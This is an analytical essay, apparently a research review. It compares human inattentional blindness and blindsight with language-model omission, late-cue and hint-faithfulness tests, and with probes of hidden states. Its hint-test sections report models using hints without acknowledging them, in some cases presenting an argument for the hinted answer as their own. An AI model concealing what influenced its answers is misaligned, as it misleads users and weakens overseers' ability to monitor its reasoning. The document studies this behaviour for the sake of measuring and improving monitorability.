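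In the fifth experiment, 71.0% of people shown the shape said "yes", as did 7.2% of the 2,761 people shown no extra shape. These rates give a d′ of 2.01 and a criterion of 0.45, so people leaned towards "no". The criterion was 0.31 in the second experiment and 0.85 in the fourth. People were therefore most reluctant to say "yes" in the fourth, which was one of the experiments where the item was in view for five seconds.

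It is less clear that participants were too reluctant to say "yes". An anonymous reviewer, whose comments Nartker and colleagues answer alongside the paper, calculated that 29% of people shown nothing extra would have had to say "yes" for the criterion in the fifth experiment to be neutral, which the reviewer found hard to imagine. A neutral criterion is best only if the item is present half the time and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. People who have just done several ordinary trials have good reason to expect nothing unusual, so some caution is sensible.

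A strict criterion also doesn't fully explain the results of the people who said "no". If everyone's evidence followed the theory's two bell curves, those who missed the shape in the fifth experiment would have had, on average, about 0.8 units more evidence than people who were shown no shape. Their d′ was only 0.12 for colour, 0.23 for shape and 0.03 for side. These numbers aren't strictly comparable, because detecting a shape is a different task from naming its colour, but the gap suggests that many of these people had very little information to report by the time they chose, either because they never had it or because they had lost it.

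### How confident were the people who said "no"?

If people say "no" out of caution, those least sure of their answer should know the most about the item. The third experiment tested this by asking people to rate their confidence from 0 to 3. Among the 829 people who said "no" with a confidence of 0 or 1, 60.3% chose the correct side. Among the 805 who gave a 2 or 3, only 51.2% did, which is indistinguishable from guessing. So among people who said "no", most of the knowledge about the item belonged to those who had reported low confidence.

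Nartker and colleagues emphasise a narrower group, the 204 people who gave the highest confidence rating, 3. Their d′ was 0.34, with a confidence interval of 0.08 to 0.60. But only 115 of them chose the correct side, when guessing would produce about 102, give or take seven, and those who gave a rating of 2 scored slightly below 50%. This is weak evidence that anyone who was sure of seeing nothing had perceived the line.

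The reviewer suspected that some of the 204 had misused the scale. Eighteen of them said they were highly confident both that they had noticed nothing and that they knew which side the line was on. Nartker and colleagues reply that these answers are compatible, because a person's evidence for a line may be too weak on either side to count as noticing something but still clearly stronger on the left than on the right. They also checked for misuse among the 2,677 people who were highly confident that they *had* noticed something, and only 1% of those gave the lowest confidence rating for which side the line was on.

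Fourteen of the 18 were right about the side, more than guessing would normally produce, so they probably did perceive the line. It is unclear whether they meant to deny noticing it or had misread the first question. The rest of the group scored 54%, well within the range of chance.

### What the reviewers disputed

The same reviewer thought the results supported a more modest conclusion, that yes/no questions overstate inattentional blindness by up to about eight percentage points. In the first experiment, 39 of the 107 people who said "no" chose the wrong side. If those 39 were guessing, then about 39 others guessed correctly, which leaves 29 who knew the answer. No longer counting those 29 as blind lowers the rate of blindness from 28.6% to 20.9%. For the fifth experiment, the same calculation lowers it from 29.0% to between 26.4% and 28.7%, depending on the feature.

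Nartker and colleagues reject this calculation because it sorts people into those who saw the item and those who didn't. An observer who gets 70% right in a forced choice might see the item clearly on 40% of trials and guess on the rest, or might have weak evidence on every trial. Nartker and colleagues favour the second account, in which inattention degrades perception without abolishing it. With one trial per person, the percentages fit either account. The confidence ratings show that some people who said "no" had more information than others, but a mixture of people who saw nothing and people who saw something would also produce that pattern.

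The reviewer also objected that nobody did a final trial with full attention on the unexpected item, so there is no proof that people could have seen it easily. The objection matters more for the brief line at the edge of the display than for a bright shape that stayed in view for five seconds.

The second reviewer was Michael Cohen, another of Block's opponents. Cohen pointed out that many well-known studies, including the gorilla study, ask more than one question. Nartker and colleagues reply that most of those questions are still yes/no, and that some studies use the extra ones to classify more people as blind. A 2001 study by Most and colleagues, for example, counted people as blind to the object if they said they had seen it but could not describe it.

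Cohen's more serious objection is that people can guess correctly from information they are not conscious of. In experiments on masked images, people often say that they saw nothing and are only guessing, but still do better than chance. The third experiment gives some support to this objection, since half of the people who said "no" gave their choice of side the lowest confidence rating. Nartker and colleagues accept this possibility. They argue that a deliberate judgement about a feature is evidence of conscious perception unless there is a good reason to think otherwise, but they call this claim "tentative and secondary". Their main finding is that people who denied noticing the item could, as a group, identify some of its features, and this holds whether or not they perceived those features consciously.

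### Blindsight

Blindsight is the best-known example of people using visual information they say they don't have. It follows damage to the primary visual cortex, where most visual signals enter the cortex. Patients report seeing nothing in the affected part of their visual field, but when an experimenter makes them choose an answer, they can often say how something moved or what shape it was.

*Transcranial Focused Ultrasound for Identifying the Neural Substrate of Conscious Perception* (Freeman, Odegaard et al., 2025) describes two signs that distinguish blindsight from ordinary weak vision. The first is a mismatch between two detection tests. In one, the patient says whether a target was present, and in the other, the patient must choose which of two intervals contained it. After the usual √2 correction for having two intervals to compare, d′ should be the same in both tests. Azzopardi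 and Cowey (1997) found that in blindsight, d′ was still much lower in the yes/no test.

A strict criterion alone cannot produce this mismatch, because it leaves d′ unchanged. Blindsight therefore differs from inattentional blindness, where a bias towards answering "no" may explain some of the misses.

The second sign is low metacognitive sensitivity, meaning that a person's confidence differs little between right and wrong answers. Persaud and colleagues tested this by letting the patient G.Y. bet on his answers. He was right on 75% of trials, so a person with ordinary insight would have won money by betting more when the evidence was strong. G.Y.'s bets differed less between right and wrong answers than his accuracy should have allowed.

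Phillips nevertheless argued in *Blindsight is qualitatively degraded conscious vision* (2021) that patients have some conscious vision, but fail to acknowledge it because it is so poor and because they answer conservatively. A drifting criterion could explain the mismatch between the two tests, which is otherwise a problem for this view. If a patient's criterion changes from one trial to the next, the yes/no answers become noisier and their d′ falls, while the forced choice is unaffected. Unequal spreads in the evidence could also distort the yes/no d′, and unstable standards for confidence could similarly weaken the link between bets and accuracy.

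The drift would have to be large, however. If the criterion is normally distributed, it would have to vary about 1.7 times as much as the evidence to halve the yes/no d′. So caution may well explain why patients say "no" so often, but the full pattern requires either a very unstable criterion or some loss of access to the information.

Blindsight shows that Nartker and colleagues' results could reflect unconscious perception, but not that this is likely in people with undamaged brains. Freeman and colleagues report that many attempts to produce the same pattern in healthy people by masking images have failed, although a few recent ones look promising. And in the third experiment on the cross task, people who were less confident in their "no" made better choices, which is some sign of insight. But this compares different people, whereas metacognitive sensitivity concerns how one person's confidence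 varies from trial to trial.

### Measuring perception without a report

Because the problem lies in the reports, some researchers try to infer what people perceive without asking them. They also want to separate brain activity that accompanies perceiving something from activity that accompanies talking about it or pressing a button.

These no-report designs often use binocular rivalry, in which each eye is shown a different picture and the person's experience switches between them although neither changes. If the pictures drift in opposite directions, the eyes make small involuntary movements that follow whichever one the person currently sees. Frässle and colleagues used these movements in 2014 to track the switches. Freeman and colleagues say that many no-report studies still find activity in the prefrontal cortex, which is necessary for consciousness according to some theories. Block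 objects that people may still think about what they see when nobody asks them to report it, so removing the report may not remove everything that follows perception.

A more basic objection is that researchers must first know that the eye movements track experience, and they usually establish this by comparing the movements with reports. The measure may then inherit the faults of those reports, including a strict criterion. It may also fail where it is needed, because eye movements that match reports in attentive, healthy people might continue in someone who is inattentive or has blindsight, and researchers could not tell from the movements whether that person was having the experience. A probe trained on human judgements has the same weakness.

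Such measures can still be useful. People first judged thermometers against their own sense of hot and cold, and later trusted thermometers over that sense because different thermometers gave consistent readings. Researchers could come to trust measures of perception in the same way, but they still disagree about what a measure indicates when it conflicts with a person's report.

In 1999, Rees and colleagues found that the brain did not respond differently to words and meaningless strings of letters when people weren't attending to them. In 2012, Pitts and colleagues found that an unexpected pattern of lines produced the same early electrical response in the brains of people who noticed it and people who didn't. Together these results suggest that the brain processes the form of an unnoticed item further than its meaning, though the observation that people notice their own names is evidence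 against this. Some researchers take the early response as a sign of unconscious processing, while Nartker and colleagues think it could equally reflect a faint awareness that people did not report.

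## Behavioural tests: narrow tasks, late cues and unacknowledged influence

A surprise question works only once on a person, but a language model starts each conversation afresh, so a researcher can give it the same material with and without a distracting task and compare the answers. Such tests need only a model's outputs, so they work on commercial models whose internal states outsiders can't inspect. They can show that an answer left something out, or that something the model never mentioned changed its answer, but they less easily show what the model had worked out before anyone asked.

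### Narrow tasks

*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) adapts the gorilla experiment to language models. Each of 64 written radiology scenarios described a lung nodule and a second, more dangerous finding, such as a tension pneumothorax (a collapsed lung under pressure). Four models received each scenario with each of three instructions. The open instruction was to report all clinically significant findings, the focused one was to provide a detailed work-up of the nodule, and the strict one was to report only the nodule and mention nothing else.

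Shin compares each model only with itself on the same scenario. Let R be 1 if the answer mentions the second finding and 0 if it doesn't. For model m and scenario i, the gap is

gap(m, i) = R_open(m, i) − R_task(m, i)

The model's overall gap is its average gap over the scenarios where R_open is 1. If a model fails to mention a finding even when told to report everything, it may be unable to recognise the finding, so the scenario can't count as an omission. The open instruction serves the same purpose as the final, full-attention trial in Mack and Rock's test.

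The first three columns below give the share of answers that mentioned the second finding. The last column, from a further test with chest images, gives the share that mentioned a yellow star on the image while the model was counting ribs.

| Model | Open | Focused | Strict | Star, while counting ribs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | about 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
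| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

The focused instruction is the most realistic of the narrow instructions, since a doctor might ask for a work-up of a nodule without meaning to exclude everything else. The measured rates of mentioning the finding under this instruction are probably somewhat too low, because the two language models judging the answers read only the first 1,500 characters of each. When Shin repeated the focused test three weeks later and had the judges read whole answers, the two OpenAI models mentioned the finding in 19% to 20% of scenarios. They still omitted it in most scenarios, but they completed the work-up about nine times in ten, so they were not simply doing the task badly. The effect was weaker in 36 driving scenarios, where the models had to report on the vehicle ahead.

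For the image test, Shin put a star or a faint disc on 12 chest images and asked the models either to count the pairs of ribs or to describe everything they saw, "including anything unexpected or artificial". Given the second instruction, they mentioned the star on 79% to 96% of the images. But that wording is a strong hint, and wording also affects how often models detect concepts that researchers have injected into their internal states. GPT-4o claimed to see an artificial object on 36% of the images that had none. Sensitivity (d′) under the second instruction was still between 1.38 and 2.32, so the models could tell images with an object from those without one. While counting ribs, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini never mentioned an object, whether or not one was there. The counting task therefore has no usable d′, and the result can't show whether counting made the models less sensitive to the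 object or only kept them from mentioning it.

The models may have been just following instructions, but Shin argues that this is part of the effect rather than a rival explanation, because instructions are how a task narrows attention in both people and models. People also miss the gorilla because they have been told to count passes. Doctors can be misled in the same way. In one study, 11 of 12 ophthalmologists missed signs of iron toxicity when asked whether the patient had melanoma.

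The reply is fair, but it omits a difference between the two experiments. Simons and Chabris asked their observers afterwards whether they had seen anything, and many said no, whereas Shin didn't ask the models. A radiologist ordered to mention only the nodule may have seen the pneumothorax too, and the strict instruction was an order of this kind. The focused instruction is better evidence because it doesn't forbid anything, but a model that left out the finding might still have reported it if asked. Shin does describe the effect as one on what models report, and doesn't claim that they have a human-like limit on perception.

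Other results in the same work suggest that much of the effect depends on what a model treats as belonging in its answer. With 24 of the scenarios, Shin varied the number of questions about the nodule. A single question cut reports of the second finding from 100% to almost none, and the answers averaged 189 characters. With three questions, the answers averaged 1,046 characters, and Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned the finding 88% of the time. If the burden of the task caused the omissions, adding questions should have made them more common. The OpenAI models stayed at zero, however, so longer answers don't always help. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned the finding in 96% of scenarios even when instructed not to, and called it "a critical finding that I can't ethically ignore". GPT-5, which reasons before it answers, never mentioned it, but the focused comparison had only nine usable pairs of answers because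 the model often reached its token limit.

A researcher could test the objection by asking the model, later in the same conversation, whether the scan showed anything else that needs urgent attention. Asking the same question in scenarios with no second finding would give the false-alarm rate. A model that then named the pneumothorax would still have had the information but left it out of its first answer. A model that said there was nothing else would be much more like the people who said "no" to Nartker and colleagues.

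Shin's practical remedy is a second reader. Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the original description and a narrow report by GPT-4o-mini, and had to flag any critical finding that the report omitted. GPT-4o-mini had mentioned none of the 24 dangerous findings, and the second reader caught all of them. This is not very surprising, because the second reader was in effect doing the open task, on which every model had scored about 100%. With only 24 scenarios, the result is also compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 12%. The number of false alerts is more useful. The second reader raised three in 24 scenarios without a second finding. It disputed the advice about the nodule once and flagged missing negative or stability statements twice, but it never invented an acute condition.

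Narrow instructions have a similar effect on image captions. In *DMV-Bench* (2026), a model instructed to focus on a product's attributes named both an incidental item planted in the picture and its colour in 16.5% of 1,000 captions. That figure alone doesn't show how many of the items the model could have named.

The same problem affects a much larger test of missed cues. In *MixRea*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models 2,246 multiple-choice questions about short stories. Each original story came with several questions. The researchers paired questions that had different answers and had GPT-4o work the premise of one into the story as an unobtrusive cue. The model being tested then saw the other question. The correct option combined the right answers to both questions. Of the other three, one contradicted the cue, one fit the cue but got the visible question wrong, and one got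 the visible question right but added something unrelated.

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 67.9% of questions correctly. Cai and colleagues count a cue as ignored when the model picks the option with the unrelated event, which happened on 9.4% of questions for Gemini and up to 20.3% for other models. But a model that missed the cue would have little reason to prefer that option to the one that contradicts the cue, which Gemini chose about 14% of the time, judging by the published rates. Gemini might also have noticed the cue and drawn the wrong conclusion. A model's choice of option therefore doesn't show whether it missed the cue or misunderstood it.

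Cai and colleagues also emphasise consistency, the share of stories on which a model gets every question right. Gemini scored only 42.8%, which they take as a sign of unstable reasoning. But Gemini was more consistent than independent errors would predict. Stories had about 3.3 questions each, so a model with an independent 67.9% chance of answering each question correctly would get all of them right on only about 27% of stories (0.679 to the power of 3.34).

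Cai and colleagues, unlike Shin, did not first check that each model could report each cue. Such a check is possible because every cue came from a question with a known answer. Asking the model that question directly about the same story, and keeping only the items it answers correctly, would make the benchmark a proper test of omission.

### Late cues

Nobody appears to have published a direct equivalent of Sperling's partial report for language models. In such a test, a model would read a passage, list what it contains, and separately answer a random cue that comes after the passage. Researchers have adapted other memory tests from psychology. *Can Vision Replace Text in Working Memory?* (2026), for example, uses the n-back task, in which the subject compares each item with one that came a fixed number of steps earlier. In *Memory GAPS* (2024), Mistral-7B, like people, recognised words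 from a list more reliably than it produced them in response to a cue.

The experiment closest to partial report is in *Lost in the Middle* (Salvatore, Wang and Zhang, 2025), which trained small models from scratch on lists of 64 items. In one task the model had to reproduce the whole list in any order. In another, a marker after the list meant that it had to reproduce only the last n items, with n between 1 and 7. The marker is a late cue, but it always points to the end of the list, so the cued items are not a fair sample of the whole. Models trained only on the whole-list task also reproduced the list almost perfectly, which left little for a cue to recover.

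Research on prompt order shows how much a late cue might matter. Ok and Lee's *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) tested 21 models with up to 9 billion parameters on reading comprehension. The average score was 69.3% when the passage came before the question and answer options, and 54.5% when it came after them. When the options come first, a model with one-way attention processes them without access to the passage. Models with two-way attention showed almost no difference. The models that did worse still remembered the options, and could repeat them at least as well as when the passage came first.

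The order matters for images too, but for a different reason. Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) found in *Ask Twice, Look Twice* that putting the question before the image lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's score on one demanding benchmark from 35.1% to 27.0%. The early question changed how the model encoded the image. When the question was about an adult chasing a child, the logit lens produced words such as "chase" and "child" from patches that otherwise gave more generic words. But by the time the model answered, the question was hundreds of tokens back and received little attention. Repeating the question after the image recovered most of the loss.

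In Sperling's experiments, scores with an early tone gave a natural upper limit for scores with a late one. An early question can lower a model's score even when it improves the encoding, so the score with an early question can't serve as that limit unless the question appears again at the end.

A failed late cue is just as hard to interpret. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) gave models a list of 50 names and asked for the 25th. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite was right 21% of the time. When the researchers repeated the entire prompt, so that the list appeared again after the question, it was right 97% of the time. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops did not help. All 50 names were in the original prompt, so the 21% reflects the difficulty of finding a name by number, not the loss of the name. Sperling's results were hard to interpret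 for the same reason when he used a tone to tell people to report only letters or only numbers.

Across seven models and a range of benchmarks, repeating the prompt significantly improved results in 47 of 70 comparisons and never significantly worsened them. The benefit almost disappeared when models reasoned in writing before answering, perhaps because they often begin by restating the prompt. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) found that repeating only the question made no difference, which suggests that the benefit usually comes from a second pass over the material.

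### A partial-report test for models

A test modelled on Sperling's could use passages that each contain 40 details, such as the colour of a coat or the time of a train, picked at random so that a model can't infer one from another. In one run the model reads a passage and lists every detail it can. In another it reads the same passage and is then cued with a question about one randomly chosen detail. In a third it gets the same question without the passage, to measure how often it guesses correctly.

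Suppose the free list contains 14 of the 40 details, the cued answers are right 85% of the time, and the answers without the passage are right 10% of the time. Some of the 85% must be lucky guesses, which a correction like that of Sligte and colleagues can remove. If p is the share of correct answers with the passage and g the share without it, the share of details available is

m = (p − g) / (1 − g)

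Here m is (0.85 − 0.10) / 0.90, or 0.83, so about 33 of the 40 details were available when the cue arrived, compared with 14 in the free list. If the 85% came from 100 passages with one cue each, the sampling error would be about three details either way. With two options per question, the same 85% would mean only 28 details were available.

Some of this is easier with models. A person can answer only one random cue before the memory fades, but a researcher can save the model's processing of the passage and restart from the same point with each of the 40 cues. The researcher can then count the available details instead of estimating them from a sample.

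The free list needs more care than Sperling's whole report because the model still has the passage in its prompt, so nothing fades. A model that lists 14 details may have stopped before it ran out of details. The researcher should tell it that there are 40 and keep asking for more until it adds nothing new. If the list grows from 14 to 33, the original gap came from how much the model wrote, and there is no hidden store to explain. The researcher should count wrong items as well as right ones, because some of the extra items may be false. People given a list of related words often "recall" a related word that was never on it, an effect that *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses.

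A question such as "What colour was the baker's coat?" also reveals that there was a baker and that the baker had a coat, which the model had to recall unaided in the free list. A cue closer to Sperling's tone would ask for everything in one part of the passage, such as the third paragraph. It would reveal less, but the model would have to find the third paragraph, and the experiment with 50 names shows that it may not be able to. Headings would probably help the model find the right part.

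### Has the model remembered or reread?

Even a perfect version of this test wouldn't show that the model had interpreted any of the details before the cue. When Sperling's tone sounded, the card was gone, so a correct answer had to come from something the observer had already taken in. When a late cue reaches a language model, the passage is still there and the model can attend to it again, like a person who keeps the card on the table and looks at the row that the tone indicates. The model might have looked up all 33 available details after the cue.

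How serious this is depends on what the model consults. For each earlier position, attention stores a key, which works like an index entry, and a value, which holds the content to pass on. The current position issues a query and collects the values whose keys match it best. Dinh, Ding and colleagues (2026, *Memory Retrieval in Transformers*) replaced the values with those from another prompt but kept the keys, and models tended to answer as though they had received the other prompt. Each layer has its own keys and values, which are close to the bare words in the first layers and may reflect a good deal of interpretation in later ones. The passage's keys and values are all computed before the cue, so when the model goes back to the passage, it could fetch a raw word and work out its meaning then, or fetch a conclusion it had already reached.

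*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) describes a mechanism for this lookup. When a model answers a question about one fact in a list, its internal state represents that fact's position in the list. The researchers could make the model answer with a different fact by adding the vector for that fact's position. In a Qwen model given lists of four to eight facts, this worked 82% to 95% of the time for the first fact and less often for facts in the middle. A late cue may therefore do little more than indicate which position to look up. The model's ability to answer would still matter in practice, but its answer would be weak evidence of what it had noticed.

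To separate the two explanations, a researcher could block attention from the cue to the passage. The prompt would have a short neutral stretch between them, such as "That is the end of the passage." The model can attend to the passage while processing those words, but the cue has not yet appeared. The researcher then sets attention to every position in the passage to zero, for the cue and everything after it. The model can now get details of the passage only from the neutral stretch, so any it uses in the answer must have been stored there before the cue. If the score stayed well above the 10% expected from guessing, the model would have been carrying details forward before the cue indicated which one was needed.

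The block has to cover the cue as well as the final position. Abhinandan and colleagues cut only the direct link between the answer position and the image. When the question came last, this had no effect on accuracy. Information about the image could still reach the answer position through the question tokens, which had already attended to the image. (Accuracy on these yes-or-no questions was only 59% before the cut, so the model may also have made little use of the image.) When the question came first, the same cut lowered accuracy by 9.6 percentage points. A partial-report test should also include their control, a cut of the same size to randomly chosen text, which made almost no difference.

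A high score after blocking would be good evidence of earlier processing, but a low score would be hard to interpret. The model might have interpreted every detail while reading and stored the results only at the passage's own positions, which the block makes inaccessible. The block could also disrupt the model, since its training included no such gap. When Ok and Lee stopped the answer options from attending to a passage that came before them, accuracy fell from 69.3% to 42.5%. That is 12 points below the score when the options came first, even though the options can't attend to the passage in that order either. Some of the drop may therefore come from the intervention itself.

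Testing knowledge from training also avoids rereading, because there is no text to go back to. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) asked 16 open models factual questions and supplied the first token of the correct answer, much as hearing the first sound of a word can help a person recall it. For answers at least two tokens long, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. A random first token lowered accuracy.

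The cue gives away part of the answer, so a model could sometimes complete the answer without having known it. To check this, Sok and colleagues compared correct first tokens with wrong ones that fit the same type of answer and to which the model had assigned equal probability. Models continued the correct ones more confidently, which suggests that they recognised beginnings they would not have produced. This supports the idea that a model can know an answer it fails to give. However, the result concerns facts learned in training, so it can't show that models hold unreported details of a passage they have just read.

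### Influences that go unmentioned

A hint test lets the researcher see that a piece of information affected the model, whereas omissions and late cues concern information that may or may not have affected it. The model answers a question, then answers it again with a hint that points to a different option. If the model switches to the hinted option, the researcher checks whether the reasoning it wrote before answering mentions the hint.

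Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known version with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, as Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*. They used six kinds of hint, including an opinion from the user and an answer left in the question's metadata. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude's reasoning acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for its final results improved disclosure at first, but the gains soon levelled off.

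Young repeated the test with 12 open-weight models and 498 questions and found acknowledgement rates from 39.7% to 89.9%, so the low figures for the first two models were not typical of all reasoning models. The overall rate varied by up to 12.9 percentage points depending on which of three automatic methods scored the same 10,276 answers. A keyword search found acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the written reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young concludes that models recognise the influence and suppress it. However, the drop may occur simply because a final answer is usually a short summary that leaves out most of the reasoning.

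An answer can match a hint without being caused by it. For example, a model that doesn't know the answer to a four-option question will sometimes pick the hinted option by chance. *CRoS* (2026) describes a cleaner design that uses only hints towards wrong answers, only questions that the model gets right without a hint, and open-ended questions instead of multiple choice, so that a chance match is unlikely.

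In the newest large replication, *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) kept the multiple-choice format but took similar precautions. For each of 11 models, they picked 60 difficult science questions that the model had answered correctly in at least two of four attempts. They measured how often the model chose the hinted wrong answer without mentioning the hint, and subtracted how often it chose that answer when there was no hint. The difference was positive for all 11 models, but ranged from 0.03 for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120b to 0.38 for GPT-5.5.

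Dhoot and colleagues also used hints that a model has to work out, such as an arithmetic expression whose result gives the hinted answer. With these hints, unmentioned use fell close to zero for most models. The clearest exception was Qwen3.5-122B, at 0.17, although it received a different kind of puzzle. Claude Opus 4.8 often followed the harder hints but nearly always mentioned them in its reasoning. The natural explanation is that a model can use a simple hint without mentioning it, but has to write out a calculation that is too hard to do internally. Dhoot and colleagues point out that their experiment can't exclude another explanation, that models are less likely to use a hint once they have to reason about it openly.

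Models also write things down partly out of habit. In further tests with several kinds of puzzle, they usually mentioned the hint even when they could have worked it out without writing anything. Unmentioned use of the hint never exceeded 30% for any combination of model and puzzle. This is reassuring for now, but different training could remove the habit. In the published training stages of OLMo-3, models were most open about hints after training on example answers. After the next stage, training on preferences between answers, they followed fewer hints but concealed more of those they followed, often by constructing an argument for the hinted answer and presenting it as their own.

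How often a model follows hints tells a researcher little about how often it hides them. Gemini 3 Flash followed simple hints more than any other model but was about average at concealing them, while GPT-5.5 concealed the most and followed only moderately often. A single rate of unmentioned use combines the two. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, make the relation explicit:

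unacknowledged use = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those whose reasoning acknowledges it)

If half of a model's answers follow a cue and the reasoning acknowledges it in 40% of those, unacknowledged use is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30% of all answers.

The cues in this study were signs of what the user would like to hear, for example that the user was politically liberal. Some came as a plain summary and others as raw material, such as emails or a browsing history, from which the model had to infer the preference. The researchers put the cues in the user's message or in the output of a software tool. Like Shin, they first checked that models could read the cues. When asked directly, each of the 11 models they checked identified the preferred side more than 80% of the time.

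Gema and colleagues also set a stricter standard for acknowledgement: a model had to state in its reasoning that it had decided to tailor the answer to the preference, not just mention the preference. All 15 models met this standard less often when the cue came from a tool than when it came from the user, and less often when they had to infer the preference than when a summary stated it. Instructing models to name their sources narrowed the difference between tool and user cues for seven of them, but for four of those seven, this was mainly because they acknowledged cues from the user less often.

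The cues' effect on the answers is less certain than in a test with wrong hints, because each issue had only two sides and answers took the preferred side between 43% and 58% of the time. Gema and colleagues excluded cases in which the model already took a firm position without the cue, but a model that takes a side only in the run with the cue may still do so by chance. In some cases where the reasoning didn't acknowledge a cue, the cue may therefore not have influenced the answer. Chance can't easily explain why the same text went unacknowledged more often when it came from a tool.

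None of these tests includes a follow-up question about whether the hint affected the model's answer. A model that doesn't mention the hint in its reasoning may have no access to the hint's influence, or may not treat that influence as worth writing down. A study by Cornish and Rogers, which Young summarises, points towards the second explanation for at least some hints. On 445 logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in its reasoning but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model that could not detect what influenced it would be unlikely to show such a large difference.

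Some of the missing information can be found in the model's internal states. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes work by Mirtaheri and Belkin, who trained probes on a model's state before it had written any reasoning. These probes did as well as a language model that read the entire reasoning at predicting whether the model would use a hint. Probes on the state after the reasoning predicted this better than the language model did.

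## Decoding hidden states and comparing them with answers

Many researchers besides Mirtaheri and Belkin have compared probes with a model's own answers, and the probe usually does better. Whether this shows that the model has latent knowledge depends on how the researchers trained the probe and which of the model's outputs they compared it with.

### How a decoding study works

Such a study usually begins with a property and a set of labelled examples. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model's hidden states, before it starts to answer, carry information about what a user's request requires. They labelled each request by whether it needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether carrying it out changes something, such as a calendar. Random guessing would get all three labels right one time in eight.

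Researchers must also choose which token and layer to probe. The hidden state at the last token of the prompt can draw on the whole request, and the model has not yet written anything that would reveal its answer. Choo and colleagues trained a linear probe for each property at every layer on 1,600 requests, and used 160 others to choose the best layers. If a researcher instead chose among 32 layers using the test data, the best score would partly reflect luck.

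The test requests should also differ from the training requests in more than wording. If every travel request in training were a booking, a probe could learn to recognise travel instead of bookings. Choo and colleagues therefore built scenarios that each contained one request of every kind, and took 400 of their 920 test requests from subject areas they had kept out of the training scenarios. In four open models, the probes got all three labels right 92.5% to 94.8% of the time.

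A probe may still depend on particular words. To check this, Choo and colleagues trained ordinary text classifiers on the same requests, then tested both the probes and the classifiers on 220 requests with misleading wording. One request stated how many cables were listed in a report titled "Current Stock" and then asked for that number. The title suggests a need for live data, but the answer is already in the request. On this test, the probes beat the best text classifier by about 20 to 24 percentage points.

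The same models did much worse than the probes when Choo and colleagues asked them to classify the requests in words. But the models had only four worked examples, compared with 1,600 for the probes. Some labels also follow conventions that a model could hardly guess, such as the rule that "find a hotel" changes nothing even if the user means to book one. The probes show that the information is available before the answer begins, but the models may have done worse largely because the classification scheme was unfamiliar.

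### Looking for truth without labels

Labels are a problem if the aim is to learn things that people can't check. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns and colleagues (2022) tried to find a model's representation of truth without them. They turned each question into two statements, one answering it "yes" and the other "no", so that exactly one was true. They then trained a probe to give the statements probabilities p₊ and p₋ that make this quantity small:

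(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second stops the probe from giving both statements 0.5. Burns and colleagues also subtracted the average state of each group of statements, so the probe couldn't just detect the word "yes". On average, the probes answered questions somewhat more accurately than the models did.

Properties other than truth also pass this test. Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proved that for any way of dividing the questions into two groups, some probe satisfies both conditions perfectly. In their experiments, when they added one of two irrelevant words to each question at random, the method often sorted the questions by that word. When they added a fictional character's opinion, it often found that opinion instead of the truth. Such a probe is another form of Christiano, Cotra and Xu's human simulator, because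 a consistent set of beliefs has the same logical structure as a set of truths.

### Correct answers behind wrong ones

Later studies mostly returned to training probes on labeled data. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) let four small models answer questions freely and trained probes to predict whether each answer was right. The probes read the hidden states at the words that determine whether the answer is correct, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut, whereas many earlier studies had used the answer's last token.

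Each score below is the chance that a method ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, so guessing scores 0.5. The first row shows the best of several confidence measures taken from the model's outputs.

| Method | Mistral, trivia | Mistral, maths | Llama 3, trivia | Llama 3, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best output-based score | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Probe at end of question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
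| Probe at last token of answer | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Probe at the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

Probing only the last token would have suggested that Mistral's hidden states were less informative about trivia than its outputs. For Llama 3, even the best token position gave an advantage of only 0.04 on trivia, so most of what the probe could detect there was already visible in the model's confidence.

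Probes trained on one kind of task also worked on tasks needing similar skills, but on other tasks they did no better than confidence estimates based on the model's output. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models encode several notions of truth. Each probe may instead have learned what makes one kind of question difficult, which would also explain the limited transfer.

Being able to predict errors does not imply knowing the correct answer, since a person can doubt an answer without having a better one. Orgad and colleagues therefore also used a probe to choose among 30 answers that the model generated to the same question. In some cases the probe picked the correct answer although the model consistently gave a wrong one.

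Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, built a definition of knowledge on comparisons of this kind. Take every pair of one correct and one incorrect answer to a question, and let some method score both. Then

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

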